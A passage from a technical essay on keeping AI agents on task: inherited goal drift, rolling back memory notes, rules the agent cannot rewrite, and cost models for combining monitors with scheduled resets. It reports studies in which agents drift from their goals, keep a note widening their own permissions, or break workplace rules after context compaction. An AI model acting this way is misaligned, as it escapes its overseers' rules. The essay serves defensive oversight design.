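Giving the work to a better model may not clear a deviation either. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the simulated investment fund from the earlier study by Arike and colleagues. Each agent had instructions to maximise profit, while news reports and messages from simulated colleagues pressed it to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal, but the seven newer models or model variants almost never did.

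The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through and GPT-4o mini worked for 42 steps before the handover, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

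In the harder version, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. An invoice agent could make the same mistake by seeking approval for every new invoice while leaving earlier unapproved ones marked as complete. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told that the goal applied to existing holdings as well as new money, so a handoff should specify the old work that needs correcting.

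These models inherited a complete history and a portfolio, which probably influenced them more than a short note would. The first takeover test also used a single drifted run, repeated with ten random variations, and the effect varied a good deal in a second setting, a hospital emergency room. Still, the result suggests that switching models may not fix a failing run if developers leave the context in place.

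### Deleting the right notes

Few systems can restore notes to an earlier state. The survey by Ding and colleagues includes 269 works on retrieving stored information but only 27 with any form of rollback. Those 27 also include ways of undoing half-finished workflows and effects in systems that others own. Ordinary deletion is often incomplete, because a summary or search index made before the deletion may still contain the deleted entry.

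One remedy, used in *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), is to save a copy of the agent's whole memory at every write. After a rollback, the agent can read only the restored version. The copies take up storage, and a rollback discards every later entry, good or bad. Suppose the invoice agent noted at step 78 that a supplier had changed its bank account. Restoring the notes from just before step 75 would remove both "approval not needed" and the new account number, so the next payment could go to the wrong account.

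*Memory Is a Derivation* measured the effect of such a loss on questions that depended on a particular memory. Removing the memory raised three models' failure rates by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, and distorting it raised them by 84 to 93 points. A distorted memory may still do more harm than a missing one, because an agent that lacks an account number may ask for it, while one with a wrong number may pay the wrong account.

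To delete everything written since the deviation began, the harness must know when it began, which is difficult after a late alarm. If detection delays follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the harness must delete the notes from the last $m \ln 20$ steps, about three times the average delay, to be 95 per cent sure of going back far enough. For the monitor with an average delay of 14 steps, that means deleting notes from 42 steps, of which about 28 are typically sound. For the monitor with an average delay of 69 steps, it means deleting notes from 207 steps, more than the whole invoice run.

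The CUSUM rule gives a more precise estimate, which is the last step at which the running sum was zero. But that step marks the first symptom, and the mistake behind it may have happened much earlier, even in a previous run. If $s$ is 0.8 and somebody inspects a deviating run at random, there is only a 20 per cent chance that the deviation began in that run. To be 95 per cent sure of covering the onset, the inspector would also have to inspect the 13 runs before it.

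Recording which step wrote each entry, and what the agent had read at the time, makes smaller deletions possible. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use such a record in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* to trace what followed from a faulty entry. Their method deletes the entry, keeps any later conclusion that has independent support, and repeats only the steps that affect the answer. They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 artificial cases, specifying in advance which entries were faulty. The last column gives the share of repaired cases that failed again when a fresh run used the repaired memory.

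| Repair | Correct answer | Good entries kept | Model calls per case | Failed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 19.7% |
| Trace the fault and repeat affected steps | 85.3% | 100% | 5.7 | 26.6% |
| Trace the fault and repeat nearly every step | 84.0% | 100% | 24.0 | 7.1% |

The last column approximates $s$ after a repair, but some failures occurred even with an empty memory, so bad notes don't cause all of them. Repeating nearly every step made relapses much rarer but took about four times as many model calls. In practice, someone must first find the faulty entry, and the harness must have recorded the connections while the agent was working.

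The record will be more useful if the agent adds new entries instead of rewriting old ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) identifies rewriting in place as the most damaging step in maintaining a memory, because each version builds on the errors of the last. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a system, MemLineage, that also signs each entry and checks its origin before a sensitive action. A signature would show that the invoice agent wrote "approval not needed" at step 75, but it wouldn't show that the line was wrong.

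### Rules the agent cannot rewrite

A company can also keep its rules in a file that the agent can read but not edit, and have the harness insert them into every new context. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested a version of this on seven models. Each model received a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then did other work before getting a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of trials. Reinserting the rules after each compaction took about 47 tokens and brought the figure back to zero. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern in five models, which stayed within their permissions as long as the summary included those permissions.

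In these tests the summary had only lost the rule, whereas the invoice agent would have both the rule and a note that contradicts it. Several of Menon and colleagues' models followed the inherited history even though their instructions included the correct goal throughout. So it would be safer for the harness to enforce the rule as well, by blocking any payment order without a matching entry in the manager's record. The approval setting needs the same protection as the rules file. This makes the system less flexible, since a person has to edit the file whenever the company grants a real exception.

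Reviewing notes before reuse can catch problems that no written rule covers. Mao and colleagues compared several corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. Without a correction, one of the two agent programs relied on the false claim in 36.3 per cent of runs on follow-up questions in the same subject area. This fell to 33.6 per cent when the user withdrew the claim in conversation, 30.3 per cent when the user asked the agent to correct its notes, and 27.8 per cent when the agent had instructions to treat every note as unverified. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests to correct them, so a harness should not rely on the agent to correct its own notes. Treating every note as unverified worked best, but it would force the invoice agent to confirm each supplier's details again, and the researchers did not measure that kind of extra work.

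People could review the notes instead, though reading all of them at every reset would take up much of the time the agent saves. They could read fewer by applying a principle from Ding and colleagues' survey, that an agent's authority may narrow over time but must never silently widen. A note to ask for approval more often could pass automatically, while a note saying "approval not needed" would wait for a manager's review. The plan to pay invoices in batches of ten would still pass, because it doesn't mention permission.

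## Using a fixed limit and a monitor together

A fixed limit resets many runs that have not deviated, and a monitor does not trigger a reset when it misses a deviation. A harness can use both, and the cost model for unnoticed deviations shows how to divide the work between them. The figures are illustrative and use invented inputs, not measurements of any agent.

### The cost of a monitor

As before, deviations begin at a constant rate $\lambda$ per step, each deviated step costs $w$, and each reset costs $c$. The monitor raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ at each clean step and detects the deviation with probability $q$ at each deviated step. Every alarm leads to a reset.

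A run stays clean for $1/(\lambda+\alpha)$ steps on average, until a deviation begins or a false alarm ends the run. The deviation comes first with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ and then lasts $1/q$ steps on average. Dividing the expected cost of a run by its expected length, and multiplying top and bottom by $\lambda+\alpha$, gives

$$C = \frac{c(\lambda+\alpha) + w\lambda/q}{1+\lambda/q}$$

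With $\lambda = 0.002$, $w = 1$, $c = 20$, $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the loss is about 0.08 per step, compared with 0.27 for the best cap alone. The formula leaves out the cost of running the monitor. That cost would have to reach 0.19 per step, or just under 1 per cent of the cost of a reset, to cancel the advantage.

False alarms can also cancel the advantage. The two policies perform equally well when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.011, or one false alarm per 93 clean steps. At that rate, there are more than five false alarms for every deviation. Anthropic's check on single actions, which wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of tool calls, would stay below that rate even if every block reset the agent.

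### A backstop for missed deviations

If the monitor never detects 20 per cent of deviations, however long they last, only a false alarm can end them, and one takes 1,000 steps on average to occur. The loss rises to 0.34 per step, so the monitor alone is now worse than the cap alone. Reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 steps raises the loss further, to 0.81. At the original false-alarm rate, the cap alone is better once the monitor misses more than about 13 per cent of deviations.

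*Proactive management of software aging*, by Castelli, Harper and colleagues, found a similar weakness in a 2001 model of IBM server clusters. The servers restarted either on a schedule or when a program predicted that one was becoming likely to fail. The program caught 90 per cent of such cases, and the model included no false alarms. In clusters with one spare server, prediction reduced downtime by about 60 per cent and the best schedule by about 25 per cent. With two spares, the schedule reduced downtime by 95 to 98 per cent and prediction by 85 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the servers the program missed, which stayed in a failure-prone state until they failed, whereas the schedule restarted every server about once an hour.

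They did not model the two policies together, but the agent model can. Let $m$ be the share of deviations that the monitor never detects, and add a backstop, a cap of $T$ steps that resets the agent if no alarm does. The loss is approximately

$$C \approx c\left[(1-m)\lambda+\alpha\right] + \frac{w(1-m)\lambda}{q} + \frac{c}{T} + \frac{wm\lambda T}{2}$$

The first two terms are the cost of alarms and of the deviations that the monitor detects. The last two have the same form as the cost of a cap alone, with $m\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, so the best backstop is

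$$T^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{wm\lambda}}$$

With $m = 0.2$ this is 316 steps. The alarm terms add up to 0.068 and the backstop terms to 0.126, for a combined loss of about 0.19. An exact calculation gives 0.18.

A cap used as a backstop to a monitor has to limit only the damage from deviations that the monitor misses. Here, these are a fifth as frequent as deviations overall, so the harness can wait $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as long between scheduled resets. The same approximation gives 316 steps with the monitor and 141 with a cap alone.

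The loss is 0.18 if the scheduled resets come at fixed times. If every alarm also restarts the count to 316, the loss falls to 0.17, because the harness no longer resets a run that an alarm has just reset. The figures in the table include this restart. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (Drent, Kapodistria and Resing, 2019) examines the same choice for equipment such as wind turbines, and points out that postponing the planned visit can raise or lower the total cost.

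| Deviations the monitor never detects | Backstop in steps | Loss with the monitor alone | Loss with the backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,414 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 632 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 316 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 200 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Supercomputer engineers have a formula of the same form. Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013), in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, asked how often a large machine should save its work if a program predicts some of its crashes. When crashes are rare, the best interval is about $\sqrt{2\mu C/(1-r)}$, where $\mu$ is the mean time between crashes, $C$ is the time a checkpoint takes and $r$ is the share of crashes predicted. False predictions hardly affect the interval. The researchers count a crash as unpredicted if the prediction comes too late to act on. Similarly, an agent's developer should include in $m$ any deviation that the monitor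 flags only after hundreds of steps.

A developer can't estimate $m$ from the monitor's alarms, because the deviations it measures never trigger one. Someone has to inspect a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. A rough estimate is enough, because the best backstop depends on the square root of $m$. If the true share were 40 per cent instead of 20, the best backstop would shorten only from 316 steps to 224.

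### The assumptions behind these figures

- **Constant onset.** A deviation is equally likely to begin at any clean step. If the hazard rises as the context fills, scheduled resets are worth more and the backstop should be shorter.
- **Full repair.** Every reset returns the agent to a clean state, which is untrue if its notes restore the deviation.
- **Gradual damage.** Each deviated step costs the same, and no single step does irreversible harm.
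- **One deviation at a time.** If a detectable deviation could begin during a hidden one, its alarm would clear both. With $m = 0.2$, the monitor alone would then cost about 0.20 per step and the backstop would reduce that to about 0.16.
- **Independent false alarms.** If they cluster, a developer has to measure how often they reset the agent instead of multiplying a rate per step.

The second and third assumptions matter most for the choice of policy.

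### Waiting for a convenient moment

An alarm may come shortly before a scheduled reset. Kálosi, Kapodistria and Resing (2016) studied the equivalent problem for machines in *Condition-based maintenance at both scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*. Technicians visit at fixed intervals, but a breakdown nearby sometimes lets them replace a worn part between planned visits, at a higher price. If replacing worn parts on planned visits is worthwhile at all, the cheapest policy is to replace them on every planned visit, and to replace them between visits only if the next planned visit is at least a time $t^*$ away.

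In their example, a replacement costs 4,000 on a planned visit, 10,000 at an extra chance and 15,000 after a failure, and a worn part lasts one unit of time on average. The threshold $t^*$ is 1.6 units, but it falls to 0.63 if the planned replacement costs 9,000, because waiting then saves less. Kálosi and colleagues saw no considerable difference between policies in most of their calculations. A clear exception was the case with a planned visit every unit of time and two extra chances per unit on average, where using every chance cost 20 per cent more than waiting for the visit.

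A similar rule for agents follows from the cost model. Suppose a scheduled reset is due in $s$ steps and will happen regardless of any alarm. If the run has deviated with probability $\pi$, resetting it now costs an extra $c$ and saves about $\pi ws$. An immediate reset is worthwhile only when

$$\pi > \frac{c}{ws}$$

With $c = 20$ and $w = 1$, an extra reset is worthwhile if the monitor's estimated probability of a deviation is at least 20 per cent when the scheduled reset is 100 steps away, or at least 50 per cent when it is 40 steps away. Within 20 steps of the scheduled reset, even a certain deviation doesn't justify an extra reset. The alarm threshold should therefore rise as the scheduled reset approaches, provided that the damage is gradual. If the agent might send a payment in those 20 steps, the harness shouldn't wait for the scheduled reset.

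A monitor can also have two thresholds. Poppe, Boute and Lambrecht (2018) studied this for a compressor manufacturer in *A hybrid condition-based maintenance policy for continuously monitored components*. When wear passes the lower threshold, a technician replaces the part on the next visit made for any other reason. If wear passes the upper threshold before that visit, the company arranges a special one. In one example, the best thresholds were 65 and 77 per cent of the wear at which the part fails. The lower threshold saves the most money when travel is expensive, while the upper threshold saves the most when breakdowns are expensive.

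For an agent, the equivalent of travel is the work of interrupting a half-finished task and explaining it to a new run. A score above the lower threshold could lead to a reset once the agent has finished the current file or invoice, when there is little to hand over. A score above the upper threshold would stop the agent immediately.

*Runtime reliability monitoring for complex fault-tolerance policies* (Fantechi, Gori and Papini, 2022) describes a program that graded alarms by urgency for a system of three computers, which needed at least two of them working. The program predicted each computer's reliability one, two and three days ahead. If the three-day forecast fell below 37 per cent, the computer would restart that night, when the load was low. A poor two-day forecast required a restart within twelve hours, and a poor one-day forecast required one as soon as possible. In the demonstration,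 the heavily loaded first computer triggered the mildest alarm after 7.5 hours and the next most urgent after 13.5. Restarting it at 19 hours raised the whole system's three-day forecast from just under 33 per cent to almost 70. The data were synthetic, so the demonstration illustrates the method but does not show how well it would work in practice.

### When people have to answer the alarms

A monitor helps little if nobody is free to act on what it detects. Khuntia, Zghal and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 years of maintenance for about 16,200 instrument transformers, devices that measure current and voltage, on the Dutch high-voltage grid. One policy replaced each device at 45 years. The other replaced devices on the lower-voltage lines according to their estimated condition and kept the age limit for the rest. With unlimited staff, the condition-based policy was much better because it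 spread the work more evenly over the years. With only 40 or 60 full-time employees, the two policies did not differ significantly.

If alarms wait in a queue for a person to reset the agent, the agent continues to work in the meantime. In the agent model, a wait of about 150 steps would cancel the whole advantage that the first monitor, which misses nothing, has over the 157-step cap. At 30 seconds per step, that is an hour and a quarter. A company with few reviewers could let the harness act on alarms automatically, or rely more on the cap, which needs no reviewer.

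*The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance* (de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga, 2017) lists five factors besides staffing that determine how much condition-based maintenance improves on a fixed schedule: how the equipment deteriorates, how severe its failures are, how long a repair takes to set up, how accurate the measurements are, and how much the level of wear at failure varies. Each has a counterpart in agents. A coding agent in a sandbox, an agent that sends payments and an assistant with a long-term memory differ enough in these respects to need different arrangements.

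### A sandboxed coding agent

A failed run in a sandbox mostly wastes tokens, and the harness can restore every file. The main uncertainty is whether a new run would do better. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows how much this affects the balance of recoveries and disruptions described earlier. Let $v$ be the chance that a fresh run would succeed within the remaining budget. If a monitor flags a share $\tau$ of the runs that would fail and a share $\phi$ of those that would succeed, the recovery rate $r$ is $\tau v$ and the disruption rate $d$ is $\phi(1-v)$.

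Suppose half of all runs would fail, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the runs that would succeed. Restarting the flagged runs then lowers the overall success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh runs never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Jain and Vedam also tested caps on bug reports from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. They gave two models five attempts at each of seven issues, with 30 model calls per attempt, and used the records to calculate the effect of restarting every 16 calls. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate would have risen from 82.9 to 85.1 per cent. The same cap would have lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate by 42 points, because many of its successes came after call 16. Luna's gain depended on a single failed run and did not recur on 12 new issues.

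The cap for a coding agent should therefore be a spending limit, set well above the length of that model's successful runs and measured again whenever the model changes. Five attempts per issue are too few to tune it more precisely. Jain and Vedam applied a strict statistical test to each issue at six possible restart points, and none of the 103 comparisons with usable data showed whether restarting or continuing was better.

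An alarm early in the run can trigger a restart, since a new attempt still has time to finish. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on restart points, language models looking for the first mistake often chose a late one, on average at step 39 of 100 for GPT-5.5 and step 44 for o3. A fixed restart at step 50 was also too late. If the new run must share the original budget, it is better to respond to a late alarm by ending the attempt and passing the issue to a person or a stronger model.

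A plain reset may do little for a hard issue. Jain and Vedam gave Luna a fresh context, with its files intact, whenever it made three invalid tool calls in a row. On four issues where such calls had been a problem, Luna succeeded in none of 20 attempts with the resets and one of 20 without them, and the resets raised the average cost by 57 per cent. The resets mainly let the agent fail for longer, though 20 attempts are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

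### An agent that sends payments

The assumption of gradual damage does not hold for payments. Suppose that each deviation leads to a bad payment after 30 steps, as in the invoice example. The illustrative monitor detects 80 per cent of deviations, but about 4 per cent of those it detects last longer than 30 steps. Together with the 20 per cent that it never detects, this means that about 23 deviations in 100 end in a bad payment. The 316-step backstop, which halved the loss when damage was gradual, reduces this only to about 21, because it rarely falls in the 30 steps between the start of a hidden deviation and the payment.

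The company should therefore rely first on the check against the manager's record, and use the monitor for faults that no simple rule covers, such as an invoice that looks fraudulent. It should hold outgoing payments after even a weak alarm, but the reset can wait until the agent has finished an invoice and the bank has answered. If reviewers are scarce, the held payments will pile up, and the company may have to limit how many invoices the agent handles in a day.

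Scheduled resets still help with gradual damage, such as wrong entries in the spreadsheet. They may also have low overhead here, because the invoices are mostly unrelated and the handoff can be short. If the overhead of a reset were 2 instead of 20, the best backstop would fall from 316 steps to 100. The harness could round that to a whole number of invoices.

### An assistant with long-term memory

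A personal assistant usually starts each conversation with a fresh context, so it already has frequent scheduled resets. Because its memory survives these resets, the developer should apply both the monitor and the fixed limit to the memory.

The monitor checks each note as the assistant writes it, and two thresholds work well for this. A mildly suspicious note can stay in use until the next review, labeled as unconfirmed. A note that widens the assistant's permissions should wait for the user's approval. False alarms can also do harm. If the monitor withholds a note that the user is allergic to nuts, the assistant may suggest a dangerous recipe, so it is safer to ask the user about such notes than to withhold them.

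The backstop is a scheduled review of the whole memory, which can catch harmful notes that the first check missed. The same square-root rule gives the interval between reviews, counted in conversations instead of steps. Suppose one conversation in 100 adds a harmful note, the check catches half of them, and each remaining note causes a loss of 1 per conversation until a review removes it. If each review causes a loss of 25, the best interval is $\sqrt{2 \times 25/0.005}$, or 100 conversations. Without the check, it would be about 71.

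The review needs evidence that the first check didn't use, such as the original conversations, or it will miss the same notes again. If the review removes only some of the harmful notes, the rest will keep doing damage until a later review removes them, so the interval between reviews should be shorter than the formula gives.
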